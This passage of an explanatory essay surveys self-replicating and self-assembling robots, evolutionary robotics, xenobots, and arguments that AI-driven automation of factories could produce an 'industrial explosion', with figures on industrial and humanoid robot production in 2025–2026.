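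In the experiment closest to reproduction, a finished seven-link robot stood on a platform, reached down through a slot and lifted six links, which then joined into a tetrahedron. This took about ten minutes. The researchers found a workable arrangement by trial and error, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. The new robot was one link short of a copy, although the earlier experiment suggests it could have picked up the missing link itself.

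Random movement might replace some of the steering. Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which the links received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat six-link shape formed in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. *A stochastic self-replicating robot capable of hierarchical assembly* (Kaloutsakis and Chirikjian, 2011) describes an earlier mobile robot that relied on random movement to replicate.

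A newer design from Lipson's laboratory comes closer to a full copy. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a module with two hinged triangular segments, two motors, a battery, a microcontroller and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a robot called a trilobite, and five make a seal. An operator used three commands (step forward, turn left and turn right) to steer a parent robot towards scattered spare modules. The parent collected as many modules as it had. These folded into a second robot while still attached to the parent, and a preset sequence of movements then pulled the two apart.

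The trilobite and the seal each made one copy, and these are the only successes the group reports. The copies could move, but the researchers haven't tested whether they can reproduce. NASA's team would have required that test even in its first phase. The operator also judged by eye whether each module had docked. Steering with three commands is probably the easiest part to automate, but the robot would also need a way to feel or see that a joint had closed.

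The same kind of module can work in many designs. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) describes three-, four- and five-legged robots that people assembled from one type of leg, following body plans that a computer evolved.

### Kinematic cellular automata

All these robots have only a few modules, each a complicated machine. Another proposal, the kinematic cellular automaton, uses many more, simpler modules. An ordinary cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. A pattern can travel across the grid and copy itself, but the cells stay where they are. In a kinematic cellular automaton, the cells are physical modules that can move past one another, so a group of them can change shape or assemble another group. Freitas and Merkle trace the idea to papers by Richard Laing in the 1970s and credit the engineer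 Tihamer Toth-Fejel with the name.

Toth-Fejel proposed approaching full self-reproduction in stages. Engineers would begin with a robot that assembles itself from a few very complex parts. After each success, they would double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each one, and try again. Eventually the parts would be so simple that making them would no longer be a serious problem.

*Modeling Kinematic Cellular Automata* (Toth-Fejel, 2004), a design study for NASA, rates self-copying machines on a scale that fits this plan. At "Trivial+0" a machine only switches on a finished neighbour. It makes its copy by joining two parts at Trivial+1 and four at Trivial+2. Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University had already reached Trivial+2 with an autonomous robot. Counting parts alone, the Molecubes of 2005 were at the same level, and MIT's eight-module robot of 2024 was one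 level higher. Going from eight parts to a million, the low end of von Neumann's guess for simple parts, would take about 17 more doublings. The slow progress shows that the work is still at an early stage, but it is only weak evidence that the plan can't work, because just small research groups have tried it.

During the study, Toth-Fejel changed his mind about the order of work and decided it would be better to start with simple parts that form the faces of a cell. The faces would form cells, and the cells would form three larger units: one to move parts, one to connect them and one to control the process. He estimated that a useful system of this kind would be less complex than a Pentium IV, a computer chip of the time, and found no major obstacle within his assumptions.

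The comparison with a chip is only partly reassuring, because a factory prints a chip's tens of millions of transistors together and none of them has to move. A machine with a thousandth as many moving parts could be much harder to build and keep running. Toth-Fejel also considered only assembly from prefabricated parts, as von Neumann had.

### A self-copying machine made of five kinds of block

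Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, gives a more detailed idea of how simple the parts might be. The design has no computer chips and needs only five basic kinds of block, all the same size:

- Simple blocks do nothing except form structures.
- Movers expand to push other blocks, then contract.
- Gluers join blocks that pass over them.
- Sorters have ridges that identify other blocks by the grooves on their undersides.
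- Dissolvable blocks fill gaps during construction and then disappear.

Six kinds of machine, all made from these blocks, carry out von Neumann's scheme roughly as a living cell does. Sorters identify loose blocks, and recyclers load each block onto a carrier with a matching shape. A decoder tries the carriers against the instruction tape and accepts only those that fit the next instruction, which puts the blocks in the right order. A builder glues the blocks into sheets and stacks the sheets into a finished machine. A stick-maker and a copier duplicate the tape.

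Lano estimates the size of the system by counting machines. The blocks come in variants, since a mover that pushes upwards can't replace one that pushes sideways, and the smallest workable number of types is eight. Telling eight types apart takes seven sorters and eight recyclers. With one each of the other four machines, that makes 19 machines of about 120 blocks each:

19 × 120 = 2,280 blocks

Lano thinks getting below 16 types would take "some imaginative tricks". With 16 types, the same method gives 35 machines, including 15 sorters and 16 recyclers, for a total of 4,200 blocks.

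The instruction tape is much larger, at 72,960 blocks, or 32 for every block in the machines. Each instruction takes eight blocks, so a tape with one instruction per machine block would need only 18,240. The reason for the remaining factor of four is unclear. At either size, the tape makes up about nine-tenths or more of the system, so most of the material in each generation would go into copying the instructions. Storing the instructions in computer memory would avoid this, but the system would then have to import chips.

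Sorting would also be slow. A block can be read only if it arrives with the correct one of its six sides facing down and is turned to the correct one of four rotations, so only one block in 24 is readable on a given try.

Lano simulated the machines one at a time, in a world without gravity, friction from a surrounding fluid, or rotation, where glued blocks never break apart. The design doesn't specify how materials travel between machines, how the machines get into position, or what starts and stops them. Von Neumann's controller, C, is supposed to handle these jobs, and Lano suspects that it is much more complex than von Neumann implied. The model is good evidence that simple blocks can sort, copy and build, but it doesn't yet include a complete machine that reproduces, even in simulation.

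### Who makes the modules?

The main objection to the modular approach is that the robots assemble modules but don't make them. A Truss Link contains motors, batteries and electronics, and its materials cost more than $200. Like Fanuc's robots, the robots that join these links don't increase the supply of parts. Freitas and Merkle raise the same problem with kinematic cellular automata. Of the early designs they list, only one, by Forrest Bishop, had the system assemble its own cells from more primitive parts.

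Using identical modules can even increase the need for imported vitamins. The five-module seal contains five microcontrollers, five batteries and ten motors, although a purpose-built robot could crawl and turn with one microcontroller and one battery. The MIT group reduces this waste by putting electronics only in the modules that need them. Smaller modules might use less material, but developing them has been slow. In 2005 Lipson told *Science News* that his group planned modules between a millimetre and a micrometre in size. The Truss Link is almost three times as long as a Molecube, which its designers attribute to the limits of the motors they could buy.

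Supporters reply that making modules can be a separate and simpler problem. A module factory makes a few products in large numbers, which factories already do well. It can stay in one place, and its machines don't have to be small enough for a robot to carry. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld ordered 250 aluminium faces for their passive blocks from a circuit-board manufacturer at less than 30 cents each, or less than $1.80 for the six faces of a block. Wyder and colleagues expect that modules with motors could also become cheap, but only after someone shows a profitable use for them and industry begins to mass-produce them.

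This is a good reason to develop assembly and module-making separately, but it doesn't remove the limit on growth. If a factory makes 1,000 modules a day and each robot needs eight, the number of robots can rise by at most 125 a day, whether a robot takes two minutes or two hours to assemble. Growth is then linear. For their number to keep doubling, the robots would also have to build more module factories and supply them with materials. No robot in these demonstrations made any part of a module.

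Modules could still remove much of the work of reproduction. An Autofac would probably spend more time on assembly than on cutting, and self-aligning modules make assembly much easier. A small fabricator could cut the frames and joints, the motors and chips could be bought, and robots could snap the finished modules together. Such a system would import about as many vitamins as before, but its robots would need far less of a machinist's skill.

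## The case for letting robot designs evolve

A robot that assembles modules in a fixed order makes the same robot every time, which is what an owner wants if the design already suits the job. Some researchers think that robots working in places people know little about, such as the deep sea or another planet, should change as they reproduce. Each generation would differ slightly from the last, and the robots that worked best would supply the designs for the next. This approach, part of a field called evolutionary robotics, could let bodies and controllers adapt to places and tasks that no designer had foreseen.

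Nitschke and Howard (2021) propose an ambitious version in *AutoFac* (unrelated to Feynman's Autofac). They would send a robot factory with a starting stock of materials. They prefer this to a single versatile robot, which would be expensive and leave the mission with no backup if it failed, and to a swarm of simple robots, which would have backups but couldn't replace itself with improved generations. The factory would sense its surroundings, evolve the first designs in a simulation and build them. These robots would explore and collect data to improve the simulation, then return so that the factory could recycle them into better ones. The factory would also choose experiments and set intermediate tasks, because nobody could list in advance all the steps needed to mine an asteroid.

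Nobody has built an AutoFac. Nitschke and Howard argue that experiments have demonstrated the technologies it needs, but they concede that it still needs significant advances. Their plan relies on self-healing materials and robots that fold themselves into shape. They explain how the factory would make robots but not how it would make another factory, so the number of robots would grow only linearly.

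Ten years earlier, Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of Things*, had proposed moving evolution out of the computer and into physical objects, which would make design and manufacture one continuous process. Under their definition, reproduction must make a new object and selection must eliminate an existing one. The objects must do this themselves, without a central program, so the population can grow or shrink on its own.

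### How the cycle works

The details vary, but a full cycle runs as follows:

1. Each robot has a genome, a stored description of its body and controller. It does the job of von Neumann's tape.
2. A program produces new genomes by recombination, which mixes the genomes of two parents, and by mutation, which makes small random changes.
3. A fabricator builds a robot from each new genome.
4. The new robot spends a period learning to control its body.
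5. The robot attempts a task and receives a score, called its fitness. The score might be the distance it travels in a minute.
6. Robots with higher scores have a better chance of becoming parents, and the cycle returns to step 2. The fabricator can reuse parts from the rest.

Some kind of search is necessary because there are too many possible designs to test each one. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) simulates soft robots on a five-by-five grid, and even a grid this small allows more than 10¹⁷ different bodies.

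A new robot inherits a controller that suited its parents, and may move badly if its own body has a different shape. Without the learning period, evolution could reject a good body because of a poor controller, and the population would lose variety. According to *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026), learning clearly improves results for a given number of generations, but not for a given number of tests, because learning uses tests. For physical robots the number of generations matters more, since a robot usually takes longer to build than to test.

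### Machines that build evolved robots

In 2000 Jordan Pollack and Hod Lipson, whose group later made the Molecubes, evolved simple crawling machines in simulation. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* says the machines consisted of bars and motorised bars, connected by joints and controlled by artificial neurons. Fitness was the distance a machine travelled. The researchers made the best designs on a 3D printer, and the physical robots moved much as they had in simulation but did not reproduce. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017) counts three physical machines, with standard motors that people snapped into the printed bodies.

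In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015) evolved robots without simulation. A "mother robot" designed, assembled and tested 500 small moving robots, using the results from earlier ones to design the next. *The trade-off between morphology and control in the co-optimized design of robots* describes a later version, in which the mother is an industrial arm with a gripper and a supply of hot glue. It joins two 6 cm cubes into a "child", and each cube already contains a battery, a small computer and a motor. The children can't build anything, so the population depends on one mother and a supply of finished cubes.

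The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration of British and Dutch universities, automated the construction of more varied bodies. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes how body plans evolve in simulation and a 3D printer then makes a plastic skeleton for the chosen robot. A robot arm pushes a "head" containing the battery and main computer into the skeleton, then uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton off the printer. The arm clips on ready-made "organs", such as wheels, sensors and joints, and plugs their cables into the head. The cables are ordinary headphone leads, because a round, tapered plug is easy for a robot to insert. The robot then receives its controller by radio. Nobody has to touch it at any stage, and the organs can go into later robots.

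### When evolution meets hardware

Angus and colleagues present the project as a source of lessons rather than a successful system for others to copy. The main one is that the fabricator restricts evolution much more than they had expected.

The printer's build plate was 28 cm across, but the base for the head took up 13 cm of it, leaving about 7.5 cm on each side. The printer couldn't make shallow overhangs without supports that a person would have to remove. Each skeleton also had a flat underside because it grew upwards from a flat plate. The underside is where a ground robot meets obstacles, so evolution couldn't change one of the most useful parts of the body.

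Electrical power was another limit. A motor under load can draw five to ten times as much current as one running freely, and the resulting voltage drop can reset a robot's computers. In practice, the system could power at most four limbs strong enough for walking, with no more than two joints each, whereas a simulated robot can have any number of motors.

The project tried two ways of dealing with designs it couldn't build. Giving them the lowest possible score removed a large share of the population, including robots whose descendants might have been good. Repairing them preserved more variety, but a small change in the genome might then have no effect on the repaired body or a very large one. The mother robot of Brodbeck and colleagues avoided most of these problems because each genome was a sequence of building steps. Of its 500 robots, 96% were feasible, but the range of shapes was narrower.

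Many of the Autonomous Robot Evolution project's robots were flat rings. The designers had required a ring around every head so that the organs would have somewhere to attach, and the printer left little room for anything else. Evolution also produced a few useful surprises, including a robot with a wedge-shaped body that slid around the corners of obstacles without needing to sense them.

### The pace of physical evolution

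Suppose a project runs for 50 generations of 20 robots. Each robot takes four hours to build and one hour to learn and be scored, and the equipment never stops. These times are assumptions, and fairly generous ones for a printed robot. A single production line then needs

50 × 20 × (4 + 1) = 5,000 hours, or about 208 days.

More lines would help only up to a point. With 20 lines, every robot in a generation can be ready after five hours, and 50 generations take 250 hours, or about ten days. A twenty-first line would save no time, because a new generation can't start until the previous one has its scores. *Out of Time*, a study of evolving modular robots without a simulator, treats elapsed time as the scarce resource because tests on a single physical set-up have to happen one after another.

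The hour for learning is the most doubtful figure. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, trained each of their evolved robot hands in simulation. To learn to rotate objects, a hand practised in 4,096 simulated environments at once, for 500 rounds of 32 steps, at 30 steps a second:

4,096 × 500 × 32 / 30 ≈ 2.2 million seconds, or about 25 days of practice.

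The table shows how long the same 50 generations would take if every physical robot needed that much practice.

| Production lines | One hour to learn and be scored | 25 days to learn and be scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 days | 69 years |
| 5 | 42 days | 14 years |
| 20 | 10 days | 3.4 years |

A physical robot would probably use a method that needs less practice, so the figures in the last column are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. They still explain why nearly all evolutionary robotics is done in simulation. Guo and colleagues consider evolution without simulation too expensive for all but the simplest robots.

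Fifty generations may also be too few. In one run, Guo and colleagues evolved a hand for five different tasks, using 32 designs per generation for 70 generations. The design that led from around generation 11 to about generation 55 couldn't pick up objects or hold a hammer. The hand that replaced it could do both, and had one link fewer on its long finger and one more on its short finger.

### Simulation and the reality gap

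Robots often perform worse in reality than in simulation, a problem known as the reality gap. Guo and colleagues built five of their evolved designs from printed plastic and bought motors. Their best rotating hand, which has two working fingers, turned objects at 3.66 radians per second in simulation. The physical hand averaged 1.39 on objects that weren't used in training, still almost twice the 0.74 of an earlier optimised hand, and it handled all 15 test objects. Another evolved hand picked up objects in 80% of its attempts.

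Researchers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality in several ways. Howison, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation*, recommend testing some designs physically and using the results to correct the simulator. Evolution can also favour designs that keep working when the simulator adds random disturbances. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) describes evolution on a real robot, which removes the gap but again requires slow physical tests.

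A more basic objection is that automatic design may not need evolution. Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient automatic design of robots*, call the evolutionary approach inefficient because it takes days of supercomputing. Their method traces a simulated robot's failures to particular parts of its body and changes those parts. Starting from random bodies without legs, it consistently produced walking robots with legs within seconds on an ordinary computer, and a physical robot built from one of the designs also walked. This weakens the case for evolution wherever a good simulator exists. But the method has to work backwards through the simulated physics, while evolution needs only a score for each design, so evolution can still work with materials or terrain that nobody knows how to simulate.

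### Xenobots

Building robots from living cells can avoid some of the problems of building robots. Xenobots are tiny moving structures made from cells of the African clawed frog. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm to arrange passive skin cells and contracting heart cells into a body that could move. They built six copies of the chosen design. These moved in the predicted direction and, as in the simulation, travelled less far when turned upside down.

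Some later xenobots can replicate by moving around a dish and gathering loose frog cells into clumps, which develop into new xenobots. In 2021 the same group used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a better parent shape. It found a C-shaped body, which kept replication going for more generations than the usual sphere.

This is the closest an evolved design has come to physical self-reproduction, but it lacks inheritance and a supply of parts. As *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* points out, xenobots are not genetically modified, so their genes hold no record of the C shape and can't pass it on. The shape evolved in a computer, and people then shaped the parents by hand. Xenobots also don't make the cells they gather, just as a Molecube robot doesn't make its cubes, and each cell is far more complicated than a cube.

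### Evolution in a growing colony

The mechanical systems have the same problem with parts. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the self-replication of basic elements such as motors, gears and microelectronics remained unsolved "even in principle". The robots evolved since then have still used bought motors and chips. Evolution can find a better arrangement of these parts, or a design that needs fewer of them, but it doesn't provide a way to make them.

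Selection also slows growth. Suppose every machine makes one copy per period, and selection then scraps a fraction s of all the machines. The population is multiplied by 2(1 − s) each period. If selection scraps a quarter of the machines, this factor falls from 2 to 1.5 and the doubling time rises by about 70%. If it scraps half, growth stops. Recycling would recover materials from the scrapped machines, but not the time spent building them.

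Time is a problem even without these losses. If Feynman's Autofacs evolved as they copied themselves every five weeks, 50 generations would take 4.8 years. The colony would reach a billion machines in less than three years, so most of the expansion would be over before the designs had evolved much.

A colony could avoid most of this drawback by evolving designs in a small test population, with help from simulation, and making exact copies of the best design everywhere else. A thousand test machines would be a negligible share of a large colony. Confining evolution to the test population would also limit the risk of unintended drift and be easier to supervise than the free-running evolution that led Eiben and colleagues to ask for a "kill switch". If the designs used standard modules, the module factories wouldn't have to change with each new design.

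Used this way, evolution is a design tool, and it may be most valuable for parts such as hands, where engineers have few reliable rules. But a fabricator's robot would need hands that can do many jobs, which are harder to evolve. Guo and colleagues evolved one hand for five tasks. It rotated objects at a quarter of the speed of the hand they evolved only for rotation, and it dropped the hammer in one trial in five, compared with one in thirty for the hand evolved only to hold the hammer.

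## The case for automating the whole industrial network

The Autofac, the modular robots and the evolved ones all depend on motors and chips from ordinary factories. Some researchers would therefore automate the human work in the existing network of factories, mines and power stations.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses "industrial explosion" to mean very fast growth in physical production, driven by automated factories that build more automated factories. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that individual robots will be able to replicate themselves, but expect that a large set of factories will be able to do so collectively.

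### Three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and advise them as they work. It could also use the data to reorganise whole factories, and coordinate large projects by tracking everyone's progress. None of this requires better robots, so it could begin early.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

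2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly tenfold

The first factor comes from studies finding that a firm's best workers each produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. The second reflects the gap between top firms and average ones. The third comes from assuming that many office workers move into manual work after AI takes over their jobs. The gain happens only once, because the number of people and how efficiently they can work are both limited.

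A reader of *The industrial explosion*, the LessWrong version of the essay, passed on David Manheim's objection that the estimate may be too low. If a few workers are many times better than average, raising everyone to their level would gain much more than a factor of two. But the estimate may also be too high. Top firms do well partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. They may also have better equipment, which advice can't provide. If workers and firms each improved by a factor of 1.5, the total gain would be a factor of 4.5. Many steelworks and power stations already run day and night, so better instructions would add little to their output. *The industrial explosion* suggests that output could rise tenfold "within a few years", which would leave little time to build the mines and power stations that so much production would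 need.

In the second stage, robots gradually take over physical work. People keep the jobs they do best until robots are better at all of them. Machines can then do everything needed to make more machines. Davidson and Hadshar think owners might use the early robots mainly to make more robots, because that would be the most valuable work. They tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first take about a year to double.

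The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to move this way because small objects are faster to build, which is also why Feynman made the Autofac small. This is the most speculative stage, but the first two don't depend on it.

### Why physical growth would start later

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to improve rapidly before industry does. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than industry, and all of them are done on computers. Office work also leaves documents and recordings that an AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

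Davidson and Hadshar also expect industry to grow more slowly than AI once it starts. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. They guess that robot technology takes one to four years for a similar doubling. Robots also take longer to copy. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to manufacture millions of robots.

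In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect AI to automate software research first, then chip design, and chip production last, because training a leading AI model takes about three months while building a chip factory takes years. However, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, they put the probability that growth would keep accelerating at about 80% for chip production and about 50% for software. Software research may become harder as the easy ideas run out, but doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, as long as resources last.

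### From remote work to robots

The second stage needs AI that can control robots well. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be enough. Binder defines AGI as AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Binder reasons that an AI that could do every remote job would have to be good at work such as mechanical engineering and animation, which requires it to reason about space, predict how objects will move, control things in real time and keep learning. An AI with those skills could also operate machinery if someone connected the two.

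Binder doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. These machines can do skilled work because a skilled person controls them, but they save no labour. Their hands don't have to be very good, since amputees farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

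Remote control tests a robot's hardware separately from its software. If a robot can do a job only when a person steers it, the limitation is its software. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* describes Tesla's human-shaped robot, Optimus, working as a bartender in 2024, apparently under remote control. This supports Binder's view, at least for serving drinks.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* disagrees, arguing that even a superintelligent AI couldn't make today's robots do everything people can, because their hardware would limit them. Better control software would also take time, since researchers have to test it on real robots. Tesla's experience supports the point about hardware. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, considers the hand the main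 difficulty. Robot fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, and they can't heal as skin does.

Binder answers that robots often won't need hands. A power tool has a handle and a trigger because people use it, but a robot could have the tool mounted directly on its arm. This argument is convincing for new factories, which engineers can design around robots, but less helpful for existing factories, where the first robots would have to work.

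Binder also thinks robot labour would be cheap. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, and suppose it works around the clock:

$30,000 / ($30 × 24 hours) ≈ 42 days, or six weeks

The price is plausible. Binder expects humanoids to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as they do cars, because the two use much the same kinds of parts. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid, the G1, for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for Optimus.

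The working hours are harder to achieve. *Field notes* (humanoid.guide, 2026), from a September 2026 industry summit in Stuttgart, gives figures from a Siemens speaker. Prototypes ran for two to four hours at a time, but factories need them to run for shifts of 8 to 12 hours. The industry also hoped to cut the cost of a robot from €250,000 to €30,000. The table shows how much these figures matter, on the assumption that a robot works as fast as a person and that power, computing and repairs cost nothing.

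| Robot | Cost | Value of an hour's work | Hours per day | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | $30,000 | $30 | 24 | 6 weeks |
| Same robot, two shifts | $30,000 | $30 | 16 | 9 weeks |
| Target cost, present running time | €30,000 | €30 | 4 | 8 months |
| Present cost and running time | €250,000 | €30 | 4 | 5.7 years |

Repaying the robot's cost in eight months would still be an excellent return, provided the robot lasted that long. According to Lambert, Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus wouldn't wear out after a month of use. Binder's robot would earn only $21,600 in 30 days even if it worked around the clock, so it would never repay its cost if it wore out that quickly.

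The payback time also differs from the doubling time, because a factory makes many robots and the price of each includes only a small share of the factory's cost. If the number of robots doubled every few weeks, somebody would have to build new factories just as quickly. Wages might fall too as robots became common, which would reduce the value of each robot's work.

### Humanoids or specialised machines?

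Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks the idea of humanoid robots building humanoid robots is unrealistic. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, he argues that mass production works best with long chains of simple machines, each making a single motion. A general-purpose robot is slow and expensive by comparison. One robot hand cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and training.

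Drexler gives the example of a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A chain of 1,000 single-motion machines can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make the whole product. If each simple machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money.

This advantage depends on making the same thing in very large numbers. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and makes one motion per second. Drexler's ratios give a chain that costs $1 million and makes ten products a second, or about 315 million a year. If customers want only 100,000 a year, four robots can make them all for $400,000. The chain becomes cheaper at a little over 300,000 a year, or at a higher volume if it is expensive to design. A robot maker that sells 50,000 robots a year might therefore use general-purpose robots for final assembly but make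 screws and gears on specialised lines, because each robot contains many of them.

General-purpose robots would also be useful for building the specialised production lines, since each line is different. Drexler agrees, but considers this one of the least important parts of automation because it happens so rarely. It is rare in today's economy, but in an economy that doubled every year, half of all equipment would be less than a year old, so building production lines would be a large part of the work. Drexler replies in a footnote that at such a scale it would make sense to mass-produce the production machines as well.

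Drexler most wants to automate design. AI could design specialised machines to suit the tools that will make their parts, such as 3D printers and computer-controlled mills, which need little labour once programmed. He cites a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot would have sold for about $40,000 because its arm was expensive to make. The company says AI helped its engineers reduce the cost to $1,000.

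The main argument for humanoids is that they fit into workplaces built for people. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* adds that one humanoid could do many different jobs, while most robots do only one. Davidson and Hadshar expect many of the first robots to be humanoid for the same reason, but think more specialised designs will replace them later. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, accepts that they have limits. Its *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* acknowledges that existing industrial robots are better than people at machining metal, spot welding and picking things up at high speed.

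The two sides largely agree about where automation would end up and disagree mainly about how to get there. Humanoids would matter most if companies wanted to automate existing factories quickly. If AI made it cheap to design new production lines, companies could skip much of that step. Binder's forecast is compatible with either route. Binder expects mostly arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases.

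### Robots in factories in late 2026

For now, specialised machines do nearly all the automated work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, the number doubles about every eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year, 59% of them in China, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). China's metal and machinery industry installed 78,700, an increase of 44%. This matters for reproduction because that industry makes parts and equipment for other factories.

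Humanoid production is much smaller but is growing faster. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* estimates that companies made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports, citing the research firm Counterpoint, that companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter.

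Other counts differ widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Counterpoint counted about 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026 and another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000. Every count shows output rising quickly from a low base, and according to the Chinese counts, nearly all of it is in China.

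Few of these robots work in factories. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went into entertainment, research, education and data collection, about 19% worked as guides or shop assistants, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Manufacturing therefore received about 2,900 humanoids, or roughly one for every hundred industrial robots that factories install in six months. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in parks and shops, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

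Humanoid robots in factories mostly do simple, repetitive jobs. humanoid.guide describes a trial by Arçelik-LG in which a robot tried to pick up and place a rubber part every 12 seconds and succeeded 85% of the time. At that rate it fails about 45 times in 300 attempts each hour, so a person has to stay nearby. Its motors overheated after two to three hours. Renault's robots also overheated, and Renault needed about six months to teach them each new industrial skill.

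Some companies have moved beyond single trials. According to 杨, groups of robots from AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. In March 2026 another Chinese company, Galbot, announced that its robot had passed acceptance tests on a production line at the battery maker CATL. That robot has two arms but moves on wheels, so some companies that sell humanoids are using wheels instead of legs in factories. UBTech, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, has raised its 2026 shipment target for its factory model from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

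Tesla has the most ambitious plans but has repeatedly missed its targets. In January 2025 Musk said the company would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year, but a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work, as Electrek reported. In a July 2026 filing, Tesla said it had begun building an Optimus factory in Fremont, California, in place of two car production lines. Early production had started by October, but Musk expects the factory to take at least another year to reach its planned rate of a million robots a year, according to Lambert. He expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Tesla also plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and collect training data. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the company's latest results gave no figures for Optimus production, orders or revenue.

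### How far robots build robots

Robot arms already help make other robots, as they have at Fanuc for decades. Humanoids have contributed much less. Musk had predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). If that had happened, some of them could have helped build more Optimus robots.

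Robots that only assembled other robots would not save much labour. Agility plans for 500 people to make 10,000 humanoids a year at its factory, or about two and a half weeks of one person's work per robot. Most of the value is in the parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that actuators, the motorised units that move the joints, make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Many of these parts are not yet in mass production. On a July 2026 call with investors, Musk said that no supply chain existed for Optimus, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. *Physical AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that every company uses different parts, which raises costs and makes production harder to expand.

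Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, study these supply chains for the research group Epoch AI. They divide the world's annual output of each part by the number that a humanoid needs. Most parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, gear units that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six:

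3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, another type, set the same limit of 500,000 robots a year, because 2 million are made each year and each robot uses four. The practical limit is lower because other industries need reducers too. Robots with more dexterous hands could also need three times as many reducers. Still, 500,000 a year is about eight times the rate at which companies shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. Output has recently been doubling about every six months, and three more doublings would bring it to 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière doubt that this pace is a reliable guide, because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

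Reducer production can also expand. Reducers need precise machining but not the clean rooms that chips require, and Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when budgets are unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could, however, convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant, with 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

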